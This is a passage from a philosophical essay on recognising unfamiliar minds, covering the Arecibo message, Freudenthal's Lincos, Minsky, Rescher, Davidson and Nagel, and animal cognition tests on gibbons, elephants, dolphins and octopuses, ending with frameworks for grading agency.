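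Some of the minds this leaves out might be more advanced than ours. *Decolonizing technosignatures* (2026) argues that astronomers look for pollution and other departures from nature, and that a people whose technology supported nature would probably leave nothing for our instruments to find. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) suggests that rapid technological progress might make a civilisation detectable for only a few decades.

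The makers of transmitters may also share features that other minds lack. Dunér, in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, argues that advanced technology requires a stable society with rules for working together, such as an ethics, and a complex system of communication. If so, we could infer quite a lot about the senders' social life from a signal. But we couldn't conclude that every intelligent creature is social, because solitary ones would not have built a transmitter for us to detect.

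A birdwatcher can listen for owls at night without defining an owl as a bird that hoots, though she will miss any owl that keeps quiet. SETI researchers can likewise search for signals without defining intelligence by them, as long as they don't conclude from a lack of signals that no other civilisations exist.

DeMarines also proposes studying "noosignatures", structured traces that a mind leaves in some medium and that we can recognise as a mind's work even if we never learn what they meant. We recognise the Indus Valley script as the work of minds, for example, though nobody has deciphered it, and archaeologists can identify a worked flint without knowing who made it. She suggests measuring an object's complexity by the smallest number of joining steps that would produce it, since an object that takes very many steps is unlikely to arise by chance. But she says nobody has yet applied such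 measures systematically to tools and buildings. This measure was also designed to detect life, so it may not distinguish the work of minds from that of other living things, such as a wasps' nest, which takes many steps to produce but which the wasps probably did not plan.

People have often made the opposite mistake and found minds where there were none. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, recalls that the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw lines on Mars in 1877, and that Percival Lowell later mapped them as the irrigation canals of an advanced civilisation. The lines were an optical illusion. Early in the twentieth century, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had detected radio signals from Mars, and Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. But the waves these men were studying can't pass through the Earth's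 upper atmosphere. Djorgovski remarks that people always assume aliens want to talk to us and will do so using the technology of the day.

### Reading the Arecibo message

On 16 November 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. They meant it mainly as a demonstration of human technology. A reply would take at least 50,000 years, and one of the conditions Asla (2017) lists for real contact is that both civilisations last until the reply arrives. The message consists of 1,679 binary digits, or bits. The transmitter sent ten bits a second by switching between two frequencies, so the message took less than three minutes.

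The designers chose 1,679 bits because 1,679 is the product of two prime numbers, 23 and 73. The bits can therefore be arranged in only two rectangles, apart from a single line. They look like nonsense in 23 rows of 73, but in 73 rows of 23 they form a picture showing the numbers from one to ten, five chemical elements, the components of DNA and its double helix, a human being, the solar system and the telescope. A receiver would have to share a good deal with the senders to interpret the picture this way.

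| What the receiver gets | What it must share with the sender |
|---|---|
| 1,679 bits | Radio equipment, and the idea of treating two frequencies as two symbols |
| A picture | An interest in prime factors, and the habit of representing things on a flat surface |
| The numbers one to ten | Binary notation, and the convention that a mark at the bottom shows where to start reading |
| Hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus | The practice of numbering elements by their protons |
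| The components of DNA | The guess that each group of five numbers now counts atoms of those five elements |
| A human being | The ability to recognise a thing from its outline, and some idea of what sort of thing to expect |
| The human being's height | The idea of using the signal's wavelength, 126 millimetres, as a unit, so that 14 means 1,764 millimetres |

Part of this is the same everywhere, since 1,679 has the same factors for everyone and hydrogen has one proton in M13 as it does here. But a receiver who found the factors would still have to think of arranging the bits in a rectangle. That idea would come most easily to creatures who already used flat pictures, and the creature with the magnetic field might never have come across one. The human figure would be even harder to recognise. We can see a head, arms and legs because we know what people look like, but a receiver might take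 the figure for a map or another molecule.

The message's structure is much easier to find than its meaning. In 2025, Mahon described a measure of complexity that uses no information about human bodies or DNA. It gives the Arecibo message a high score, as it does human language and photographs, gives random noise a low one, and identifies the message's 73 by 23 layout. An earlier measure, which McCowan and colleagues described in 1999, can distinguish the meaningful calls of several species from noise but detects no message in the Arecibo signal. Receivers using the wrong statistic could therefore miss the message altogether, and even those using the right one might recover the picture without ever knowing what it showed.

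### Lincos: a language from nothing

In *Lincos* (1960), the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language that receivers were to learn from the broadcast itself, without pictures. It begins with elementary mathematics. Receivers would hear an unfamiliar signal between groups of pulses, with enough examples that they could work out that it meant "equals" or "is greater than". Later lessons include short conversations in which one speaker sets another a problem and then judges the answer. Freudenthal hoped to get from there to ideas about people and how they treat one another.

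A receiver of the Arecibo message has to make several inspired guesses about one short text, whereas a student of Lincos can test each guess on the next example. But examples never quite settle what a word means. If every sum in the broadcast is correct and uses only numbers below a thousand, "plus" could mean addition, or it could mean an operation that gives the same results for those numbers and 5 for all others. If the speakers always call true answers good and false ones bad, receivers may think that "good" means "true". Freudenthal could add more examples, but another rule would always fit them, so he needs receivers who find the same rules obvious as we do.

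### Minsky: the same simple ideas

*Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985), an essay dedicated to Freudenthal's memory, argues that we can expect such receivers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought we would be able to converse with extraterrestrials if they were willing to cooperate, because they would think much as we do. He called his arguments very weak, though they are better than most offered for this conclusion.

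His first argument is that all problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials. Suppose a creature can detect fifty features of a scene, each of which may be present or absent. There are about a quadrillion combinations, so it would practically never meet the same scene twice, and if it could learn only about whole scenes, its experience would be useless. It has to group features into objects that it can recognise again. It also has to notice which changes follow from which actions, and to have goals that determine how it uses its time. Minsky therefore expects extraterrestrials to have symbols for objects, causes and goals, and even something like our nouns and verbs. He argues that creatures that perceived everything at once, instead of dividing it into things, would be at a serious disadvantage, because they couldn't apply the same mental machinery to one part of a problem after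 another.

The other argument is that simple ideas are scarce. With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky went through the first few thousand Turing machines, which are abstract computers that follow a short list of rules. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which is a kind of counting. A machine that did something similar but not identical to counting would need so many more rules that anyone searching from the simplest upwards would find many counting machines first. Evolution also tends to produce simple things first, so Minsky thinks that nearly every evolving mind will come across arithmetic.

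He adds that we can't change arithmetic only slightly. As a schoolboy he spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, and failed. If we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must be zero, and 4 plus 5 must be 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but it wouldn't work for counting sheep. This helps with Freudenthal's difficulty about "plus". The rule that changes at a thousand is more complicated than addition, so receivers who try the simplest rule first will choose the one we meant.

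Minsky's experiment shows less than he wanted. The number of rules a process needs depends on the notation, and Turing modelled his machines on a person doing sums on paper. In a different notation, counting might appear later and something else earlier. Evolution also doesn't try every possible mind in order of size. The first argument is more secure, and fits the theorem that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their surroundings behave. But the theorem doesn't determine which concepts an agent uses to store what it has learned.

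Minsky recognised some of these limits. He said introspection is a poor guide to which of our ideas are simple, since standing on two feet seems easy to us but might astonish some extraterrestrials. He thought our ideas would no longer match theirs once things became complicated, and that we might fail to understand beings who had long since stopped worrying about survival.

### Rescher: another science of the same world

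Some people have hoped to base communication on physics as well as arithmetic. *A Philosophy of First Contact* (Simons 2021) quotes Carl Sagan's remark that science is "the Greek of the interstellar Rosetta Stone". On this view, there is only one world and its laws are the same everywhere. Any scientific civilisation will then have discovered what we have discovered, and we can begin by talking about that.

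Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, calls this the "one world, one science" argument and rejects it. He says that science comes from an interaction between nature and those who investigate it, so extraterrestrials might study the same world but be interested in different parts of it, describe it in another form, and divide it up with other concepts. In *Extraterrestrial Science* he adds that their science would depend on their physical, biological and social constitution, including their senses, needs and interests. He expects that we could no more understand it now than we could understand the human science of the remote future.

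Keaton (2017), in *Science is indeed special*, imagines a cold, dark planet with microscopic inhabitants whose eyes can see one photon at a time and whose hands can feel a single atom. Nothing they experience is gradual, and even time seems to them to move in steps. They might regard quantum jumps as too obvious to mention and take centuries to think of a smooth curve. But they could certainly count photons, so the example gives us a reason to agree with Rescher about physics and with Minsky about arithmetic.

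Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* suggests that other species may do no science at all. People worked bronze for thousands of years without a theory of metals. It is harder to imagine anyone building a radio telescope without some theory, though that theory need not resemble ours.

Even if extraterrestrials had exactly our physics, we would still have to recognise it. Scholars could use the Greek on the Rosetta Stone because they already knew Greek. A treatise on electrons in an unknown notation would be more like the stone without the Greek. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016) discusses a paper by the philosopher André Kukla, who argues that the one-world argument fails even if we grant its assumptions about science and the world. Simons, too, thinks there is quite a gap between prime numbers and everyday conversation. He prefers the novels of Stanisław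 Lem, who wrote of a "myth of our cognitive universality". In *His Master's Voice*, scientists receive what may be a message from space and never find out what it means, or even whether it is a message. In *Fiasco*, an envoy from Earth realises too late that some mounds like termite hills are the extraterrestrials he was looking for. Simons concludes that we might lack the right questions as well as the answers.

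### Evidence for one side or the other

Minsky's claim is mainly about the simplest ideas and Rescher's is about whole sciences, so each could be right about his own subject. But they disagree about how far anyone could get by starting from the simple ideas, as Freudenthal proposed to do.

Researchers could test part of Minsky's view by repeating his experiment in many notations that have little in common. If counting always appeared early, that would suggest its simplicity is a fact about computation rather than about Turing's notation. Minsky hoped that faster computers would allow searches of this kind. Researchers could also build learning machines with very different senses and tasks, and see whether they all came to divide the world into objects and causes. Djorgovski thinks that artificial intelligence, which he describes as effectively alien, may give us insights into extraterrestrials.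 But a system that has learned from human writing would be weak evidence that other minds share our concepts, since it could have picked them up from us.

Decoding a message would give Minsky's view only limited support, because we would only decode messages from senders who thought enough like us, and the others would stay in the archives as unexplained noise. A hundred successes would show that some extraterrestrials share our concepts, but not what proportion of them do. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because a signal we can't decode may come from a very strange mind or from no mind at all. We would learn much more from extraterrestrials whose actions we could watch. If their bridges stood up, but we still couldn't understand any of their engineering textbooks after centuries of trying, we would have good reason to agree with Rescher.

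### Davidson: languages we can't translate

Davidson, whose view that belief requires language implies that octopuses have no beliefs, thought we could never have good reason to believe such textbooks exist. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the idea that other speakers might have concepts so different from ours that we couldn't express their thoughts at all. He identified having a set of concepts with having a language, so a creature with radically different concepts would speak a language we couldn't translate. Davidson asked what could make us think it was a language.

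Suppose an extraterrestrial makes the same noise whenever a boat goes by. We can't tell what the noise means unless we know what the creature believes about the boat, and we can't find out in any detail what it believes without knowing what its noises mean. To get started, we have to assume that it is reasonably consistent and mostly right about what is in front of it, and then look for meanings that fit. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought that without it we couldn't interpret anyone, including people who speak our own language.

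He gives an example with two similar kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. A ketch sails past and your friend admires the handsome yawl. Perhaps he didn't see clearly where the second mast was, or perhaps he uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You decide between these by considering what else he says and does. So you can find him mistaken about one boat only if you agree with him about much else. If you interpreted him as wrong about masts, sails, water and everything else, you would have no reason to think he was talking about boats.

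The Arecibo message contains a mistake of this kind. It gives the number of base pairs in human DNA as about 4.3 billion, but the correct figure is about 3.2 billion. A receiver that had somehow examined a human being could recognise the mistake only if it had read our other numbers correctly.

Davidson concludes that we could not identify a language with wholly foreign concepts. If we can interpret a creature's speech, we will find that it agrees with us about most things, and if we can't, we no longer have a reason to think it was speaking.

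Davidson rejects the idea that the creature's sentences could be true even if we can't translate them, because he thinks we have no idea of what truth in a language is apart from translation. We explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying in English that snow is white. He also doubts that a third party could vouch for an untranslatable language. Suppose we translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians seem to tell us that they can translate Plutonian, though we can't. We should then wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly.

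If Davidson is right, any speakers we could recognise would share with us a large body of true beliefs and some respect for consistency. Kant wanted more than this. We easily understood the borrower who kept the boat, because she was right about boats and their owners and took sensible means to her ends. Charity doesn't require us to suppose that she regards a promise as a reason. Davidson's argument therefore supports thin universalism more than full universalism. He also didn't say that all speakers share one set of concepts, because he thought that if we couldn't make sense of there being many such sets, we couldn't make sense of there being exactly one.

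### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines a world where nobody's mind develops beyond the age of nine. The people there can talk and reason, but they will never understand the theory of relativity. If one of them suggested that some truths were beyond them all, she would be right, even if another used Davidson's argument to argue that her suggestion made no sense. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position. There may be beings with concepts we could never acquire, or features of the world that nobody has the concepts to describe.

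A defender of Davidson can say that we understand this story only because we know relativity and can see what the nine-year-olds are missing. Nobody can tell us what we are missing. But we can suppose that we are missing something without knowing what it is, just as a person can reasonably believe that there are books they will never hear of without being able to name one.

Nagel seems right that there could be a language we could never translate. The claim that nothing could show us such a language rules out its existence only if we could recognise everything that exists. Davidson would say that he doesn't rely on this principle, because the word "language" has no meaning for us beyond what we could interpret. But our ordinary idea of a language includes speakers telling one another things, and they could do this even if we had never existed.

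Davidson's argument may not even rule out our having evidence of thoughts we can't translate. Suppose the nine-year-olds land on Earth and learn our words for food, boats and weather. They notice that some of us exchange pages of marks, argue about them and cross a few out, and that bridges stand when the builders have followed the marks and often fall when they haven't. The nine-year-olds would have good evidence that the marks mean something they can't understand. They would still need charity, since they would have to understand that we were building bridges and wanted them to stand. But they could use what they understood as evidence of what they didn't. So Davidson's argument is strongest when we can translate none of a creature's language and can't make sense of its actions either. Even then, it shows that our evidence is limited, not that such minds can't exist.

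With radio signals, our evidence is even more limited. Davidson's interpreter stands next to his friend and can see the boat, but someone who receives a message from M13 can see only the message and can't usefully ask a question. The two parties share mathematics, physics and the signal itself, but little else that either could point to. We might therefore fail completely to understand a species by radio but get on well with it in person.

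Charity can also lead us to see minds where there are none. Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, says that the weather performs sophisticated computations, though we have no obvious way to attribute purposes to them. An ingenious enough interpreter might find a scheme that translates a century of storms into true sentences, but this would not show that the storms were communicating. Minsky suggests testing independently whether something can solve new and difficult problems quickly. By his estimate, evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. A creature that passed this test would at least be worth trying to interpret, but we can hardly apply the test to the sender of a single signal.

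### Does meaning travel with a signal?

In *A Philosophical Approach to CETI*, Pasha (2025) criticises the whole project of communicating with extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI). He compares two collections of papers on the subject, from 1974 and 2024, and finds that the contributors to both mostly expect extraterrestrials to have technology like ours and think of communication as encoding, sending and decoding information. He thinks they have no good reason for either assumption.

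The first generalises from human beings alone, so it faces the difficulty Kant saw in having only one rational species to study. Pasha notes that Philip Morrison, a physicist who contributed to the 1974 collection, admitted that nobody had a strong enough theory to support the generalisation. In the later collection, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum makes the related point that human language rests on a long biological, social and cultural history, so expecting extraterrestrials to have a language like ours means expecting them to have had a history like ours.

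This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that extraterrestrials have radio telescopes because we do. But an astronomer can listen for radio signals without believing that most intelligent species send them. The criticism also applies at most partly to Minsky's argument, because he starts with the limits that any problem-solver would face and then compares the result with human beings. To refute him, Pasha would need to show that a mind could work within these limits without the concepts of object and cause.

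Pasha's second criticism is that a signal doesn't contain its own meaning. A series of pulses carries a message only for someone who can distinguish the pulses and knows what they stand for, and he infers that what we call information in the world is really information in the human world. That inference goes too far, because extraterrestrials with a radio receiver could distinguish two frequencies without our help, and the mathematician Claude Shannon deliberately defined the amount of information in a signal without reference to its meaning. But Pasha is right that receivers have to supply a great deal themselves. Anyone in M13 who received the 1,679 bits would have to know how to interpret them to see the portrait.

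Pasha wrongly infers that communication with extraterrestrials would not work by transmitting information. Even two friends who understand each other perfectly need sound waves to talk. Freudenthal also assumed that his receivers wouldn't know the code, and wrote *Lincos* to teach it to them.

Pasha's own account starts with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who thought that each organism lives in an *Umwelt*, the world as that organism can perceive and act on it. Pasha claims that organisms can communicate only through what their worlds have in common, which depends on shared biology and experience. This is plausible for a dog and its owner, who share doors, dinners and walks. It may be too strict for species from different planets, which would share no ancestors but might both have learned to count.

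He proposes that researchers look for extraterrestrial organisms instead, and separately study the kinds of intelligence on Earth. Denning and Marino, in *Thinking about Intelligence in the Universe*, also recommend starting with Earth. They say that astrobiologists have made little use of what biologists know about the intelligence of other animals, and have neglected the long period between the first life and the first transmitter. An animal is also much easier to interpret than a distant signal, because we can see what it is doing when it makes a noise and change its surroundings to test whether we have understood it.

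## Animals that failed tests built for humans

Changing an animal's surroundings and watching what it does can still mislead us if the changes suit our bodies better than its own. Psychologists have tested animals for more than a century, and some animals that failed one test have passed a slightly different one. In these cases we can often work out what the failed test was measuring.

### Gibbons and strings

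Gibbons, small apes that live in the trees of southern Asia, once had a reputation for being rather stupid. One common test offers an animal several strings, only one of which is tied to food, to see whether it understands which one to pull. When researchers laid the strings flat, gibbons did nothing with them. In Scientific American's *Different Minds*, Frans de Waal explains that a gibbon's hand is shaped like a hook for hanging from branches and is bad at picking up something thin from a flat surface. In 1967 Benjamin Beck arranged the strings so that gibbons could grab them, and the gibbons did as well as other primates. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* gives the same explanation but describes a test with a stick and a banana instead of strings.

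The original test had measured how well a gibbon could pick up a string. Beck only made the strings easier to pick up. His gibbons still had to choose the right one, so the problem itself was no easier. Even primates may not all be able to take the same tests, because a hand that can catch a branch at speed may be useless for picking up a string from a table. People sometimes assume otherwise because primates see and handle things in similar ways.

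The gibbons may have understood that pulling a string moves whatever is tied to it, or they may simply have pulled any string that led to food. To separate these possibilities in other primates, researchers cover the working strings and lay identical, unattached strings on top of the cover. An animal that knows what strings do should choose better when the strings it can see are the ones that move the food, while an animal that only follows the pattern should choose equally well with or without the cover.

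### An elephant and a plastic cube

Elephants have large brains and often use tools, but they had done poorly on problems that chimpanzees solve suddenly. *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder, Galloway and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington: two females, aged 33 and 61, and a seven-year-old male called Kandula. The researchers put fruit on the far side of bars and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves with the sticks and pried at the doors, but none used a stick to reach for the fruit.

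The researchers then hung fruit overhead in the yard and provided sticks and something to stand on. The females had an aluminium tub, and Kandula had a plastic cube that he already knew as a toy. In 28 sessions the females never moved the tub. Kandula made no progress for six sessions. In the seventh he walked away from the food, came back a minute later, rolled the cube underneath it, stood on the cube with his front feet and reached up. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossom on an overhanging tree. He later fetched it from a passage, though he couldn't see it from the entrance to the yard. When the researchers took the cube away, he stood on a tractor tyre, and in another experiment he stood on a large ball.

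Foerder and colleagues blame the earlier failures on the sticks. An elephant finds food by smell and touch with the tip of its trunk. When it holds a stick, the tip curls back and may close, making the food harder to locate. If they are right, the stick test measured whether elephants would give up their best sense for a longer reach.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The females could have used the tub without holding anything in their trunks, and keepers had trained them to push large objects, yet they never moved it. Beck's new test made gibbons look much cleverer, but this one did so for only one young male, the only elephant with the cube. He may have been more inventive than the females, or just more playful.

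Foerder and colleagues call Kandula's solution insightful because it came suddenly, without visible trial and error. Epstein (1985), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, describes pigeons that did something similar. They had learned to push a box towards targets and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a small model banana. When the banana was out of reach and the box was elsewhere, they could solve the problem. Epstein (1987) explains how this could happen without insight. As the bird pushes the box closer to the banana, the scene looks more and more like the one in which it learned to climb and peck, so it stops pushing and climbs. Competition between the two habits probably also explains why the bird hesitates at the start, as if it were thinking.

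Keepers had taught Kandula to stand on a tub and had seen him push things, but nobody had taught him to push something into place so he could stand on it. Epstein's explanation might fit his first success. It fits less easily with his fetching the cube from out of sight or using a ball instead. *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024) collects the many definitions of insight that animal researchers have used. Some require the animal to imagine a solution before acting, others only that it combine things it can already do. Both Kandula and the pigeons had insight by the looser definitions, but we can't be sure that Kandula had it by the stricter ones.

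### A mirror large enough for an elephant

Psychologists have used mirrors to study mental development since the nineteenth century, partly because infants can't describe what they know. *Simian Selves* (2026) recounts how Gordon Gallup adapted the method for four chimpanzees in 1970. In his test, a researcher marks an animal somewhere it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to touch the mark. If it does, it seems to recognise itself. But the test suits animals that rely on sight and don't mind looking at a face. National Geographic's *Elephants recognise themselves in mirror* points out that dogs rely mainly on smell, and that gorillas may avoid the mirror because they treat direct facial contact as aggression.

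Two Asian elephants had failed an earlier mirror test. The mirror was small and beyond the reach of their trunks, and Gizmodo reports that they could see only their legs in it. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, gave three females at the Bronx Zoo a mirror nearly two and a half metres square, which they could touch. Two tried to climb the wall to look behind it. All three began to behave in ways the researchers had not seen without the mirror, such as moving their heads in and out of view. One slowly pulled her ear towards the mirror.

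The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other. An elephant called Happy touched her head 12 times while she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the white cross. The other two elephants never touched either cross, and Happy didn't touch either one when the researchers marked her again on later days.

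The invisible cross was a control, made from almost the same paint as the white one. If Happy had felt or smelled the white cross, she should have touched the invisible one too. The researchers also wanted to paint a visible cross and cover the mirror, but they couldn't isolate the elephants, and a companion might have noticed the mark. Without that control, we can't be completely sure that Happy learned about the cross from the mirror. The 12 touches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an elephant that found the mark some other way would probably have kept touching the same place.

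Plotnik and colleagues suggest that the other elephants may have recognised themselves without caring about the paint. Elephants cover themselves in mud and dust, so a small mark may not matter to them. In another study, three gibbons showed no clear reaction to dye that they could see only in a mirror, but they also ignored dye on their own hands, which they could see directly. For animals like these, the mark test may partly measure how much they care about being clean.

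Gallup called the elephant evidence compelling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *But do they all think they're fat?*. Gizmodo goes further, saying elephants pass with flying colours when researchers do the test properly. In this study, one elephant passed once, which can show that some elephants have the ability but not that most do. Researchers still cite results like this as facts about the whole species. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025), for example, lists insight and self-awareness among the abilities of Asian elephants and cites both of these studies.

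### Changing the test until the animal passes

When an animal fails a test, a researcher who believes it is intelligent can always blame the test and try another version. But if the animal has a one in ten chance of passing each version by luck, it has about a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. The researcher may then conclude that she has finally found the right test, when the animal was only lucky.

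A fair change to a test removes an obstacle that the test wasn't meant to measure. Gizmodo reports that chimpanzees did badly when researchers asked them to recognise human faces, and significantly better with chimpanzee faces. The new test still measures face recognition. De Waal also thinks it unfair to ask whether a squirrel can count to ten, since counting isn't what a squirrel's life is about. That may be a good reason not to rank squirrels by their arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that they can count.

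In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) asked elephants to stand on a mat and hand over a stick tied to it. An elephant had to step off the mat before it could pass the stick forward. Because an elephant might step off for other reasons, the researchers also ran control trials in which stepping off was unnecessary. The elephants stepped off significantly more often when their weight was in the way. The test, adapted from one for children, doesn't require an interest in mirrors or marks.

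Dolphins need another kind of control because they can't touch their own heads. Researchers had counted a dolphin as passing if it turned a marked part of its body towards the mirror, but others questioned whether this showed self-recognition. In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) therefore marked the skin around both eyes at once, with visible dye on one side and transparent dye on the other, so that they could compare each dolphin's responses to the two marks.

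Even with these controls, researchers need to test more animals. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) studied four belugas, one of which passed one of the initial mark tests. In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) tested 51 wild baboons with a laser pointer. They complain that most mirror studies have used very few animals, left out a control condition or tested only captive animals. It also helps if researchers decide in advance what will count as a pass and give the new version of a test to animals they expect to fail.

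### Morgan's canon and de Waal's reply

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His fox terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog push its head between the railings in various places until it happened to lift the latch, and then gradually become quicker. A visitor who had not seen it learn might have thought that the dog understood latches.

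This is sensible advice for someone who sees only the finished trick. It is less clear why we should favor the lower faculty when we have no evidence either way, or how we can tell which of two faculties is lower. De Waal thinks such caution can hide a real likeness. If a chimpanzee and a human behave alike in similar circumstances, their close relationship gives us some reason to expect similar causes. It may then be simpler to suppose both are thinking than to invent a separate explanation for the chimpanzee.

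De Waal, in *Book Excerpt from Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals*, describes how Franje, a chimpanzee at a Dutch zoo, gathered the straw from her bedroom one cold November morning and carried it outside. He had never seen her or any other chimpanzee do this. She may have been preparing for a cold day, or she may just have felt like carrying straw. De Waal and Morgan would start with different guesses, but her keepers could test them by checking whether she took straw out only on cold days, and whether she did so before she had felt the cold.

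Smits, in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, accuses de Waal of replacing one dogma with another. That seems harsh for chimpanzees, but the argument from kinship gets weaker as the relationship gets more distant. It is weaker for elephants and very weak for octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago, and it doesn't apply to an extraterrestrial that shares no ancestors with us.

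### Comparing animals with people who don't exist

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has pointed out that we can misjudge animals because we overestimate humans, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. We base the standard for an ability on an exaggerated view of how well people perform, then conclude that an animal lacks the ability because it falls short. Researchers can make the same mistake with language models.

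The woman who climbed in through her kitchen window may have rattled the front door twice, pulled at a window that was painted shut, and then remembered a burglary in a film. If we watched an elephant solve a problem this way, many of us would call it trial and error. Desmond and Haslam observe in *What is intelligent life?* that intelligent human behaviour often comes from hunches and gut feelings rather than conscious choice, and that we tend to stop calling an animal intelligent once we understand how it does something.

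Buckner's point holds even if we don't raise our estimate of elephants' intelligence. We could apply Morgan's canon to humans as well as elephants, and we might find that people solve many problems by combining old habits, as Epstein's pigeons did. We can't rule out an animal as an agent merely because it lacks something that human agents usually lack too.

### The octopus and its arms

An octopus fits the picture of a brain commanding a body less well than an elephant does, because well over half of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. Its suckers can taste what they touch. A severed arm will still pull away from a pinch, and with the right stimulation it will unfurl much as it does when the whole animal reaches for something.

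Scientists disagree about how much an octopus's arm decides for itself. Desmond and Haslam say that cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, rely on neurons in their arms for complex problem-solving. But an octopus can also use its eyes to guide an arm towards food that the arm can't taste, so the central brain can evidently control the arm. Nobody regards a person's spinal cord as an agent, though it pulls her hand back from a hot pan before she feels any pain.

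Korsgaard argues that having one body forces an agent to be unified. This applies to the octopus as a whole, which can't go to two crabs at once. But when its arms are searching different cracks in a rock, it may not need to decide centrally what each arm should do. Like the creature with a hundred bodies, it needs unity only where its parts would interfere with one another.

An octopus could be one agent and also eight or nine, since Chai and Railton note that a system such as an organised group can be an agent while being made up of agents. Whether an arm is an agent depends on whether it pursues anything or only reacts. The answer matters for testing because most tests rely on what one part of an animal has learned being available to the rest. If an arm could learn something about a jar that never reached the central brain, the octopus might fail to show with one arm what it had learned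 with another.

### Seven capacities, a larva and a vacuum cleaner

On the profile view, we should ask which capacities an octopus's arm has, not just whether it is an agent. Chai and Railton list seven capacities and say that each may lie on a continuous scale. They use a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner as examples of agents with low profiles. They don't rate either one on each capacity, so some entries in this table go beyond their descriptions.

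| Capacity | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: detecting and representing one's surroundings, one's own state and what one could do | Detects light and immediate threats | Measures dust and has a map of the room |
| Goal-directedness: having goals and using one's resources to reach them | Looks for a place to anchor | Keeps the floor clean, which is a goal people gave it |
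| Expectation: assigning expected values to possible actions | No clear sign | Little, if any |
| Decision-making: selecting an action and starting it | Dodges threats | Turns itself on or off as the dust varies |
| Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out a series of actions over time | None | Some, if it uses the map to choose a route |
| Learning: revising expectations when things turn out differently | No clear sign | Learns the map by wandering about |
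| Autonomy: doing all this without outside control | Nobody starts it or steers it | Cleans by itself, but depends on people for its goal |

The vacuum cleaner does better on learning and the larva on autonomy. The table is more informative than a verdict on which is the greater agent. Chai and Railton think the seven capacities belong together because they jointly allow a system to pursue a goal over time and in varying circumstances. A light switch with a motion sensor also responds to its surroundings, but only with a fixed response to a fixed stimulus, and they don't think this amounts to much agency.

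Dung divides agency into five dimensions and treats goal-directedness as the most basic. A robot that chose every movement at random might move and affect things without help, but it would not be an agent, because it would have no goals. Every living thing has goals in a minimal sense, since even bacteria reliably avoid harmful substances. A more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires an animal to represent how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it. To test for this, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to it away from the lever. If the rat presses less when it returns, it was pressing for the food. If it presses as much as before, it was probably acting out of habit.

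For Dung, autonomy begins with the ability to start one's own behaviour, and increases as an agent relies more on what it has learned than on what it was born with. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later, and Dung gives scrub jays as an example. The last dimension, intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. He proposes that a creature has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. He warns against assuming that these beliefs must be exactly like human ones. Roughly, the creature only needs structured information that it can combine with different wants and correct when it gets new evidence.

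Dung can still say that one system has more agency than another if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the woman at the window has more agency than a bacterium. If she had locked-in syndrome and could communicate only by moving her eyes, she would still score high on everything except efficacy, while an octopus that opens a jar can affect the world without help. Neither would have more agency than the other. This doesn't imply that her life would matter less than it did, since Dung isn't measuring how much a life matters.

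### Whose capacities are on the list?

Desmond and Haslam argue that intelligence is a label humans have attached to a jumble of traits that helped their ancestors. Because these traits occur together in us, we may wrongly expect a sea otter that uses a tool to plan ahead or recognise its reflection. Their argument supports the profile view, which scores each ability separately. But it also raises the question of whether the abilities on the list are there because agents need them or because we happen to have them.

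The case for Chai and Railton's seven capacities is fairly good, because they are based on what it takes to pursue a goal and not on what people are like. Any creature that has to find food in a changing world will do better if it can detect things and learn from mistakes. The human model is easier to see in the capacities they link to more sophisticated agency, which include logical reasoning, self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms. An intelligent octopus making a similar list might have put the coordination of partly independent limbs near the top and considered two-armed creatures less sophisticated.

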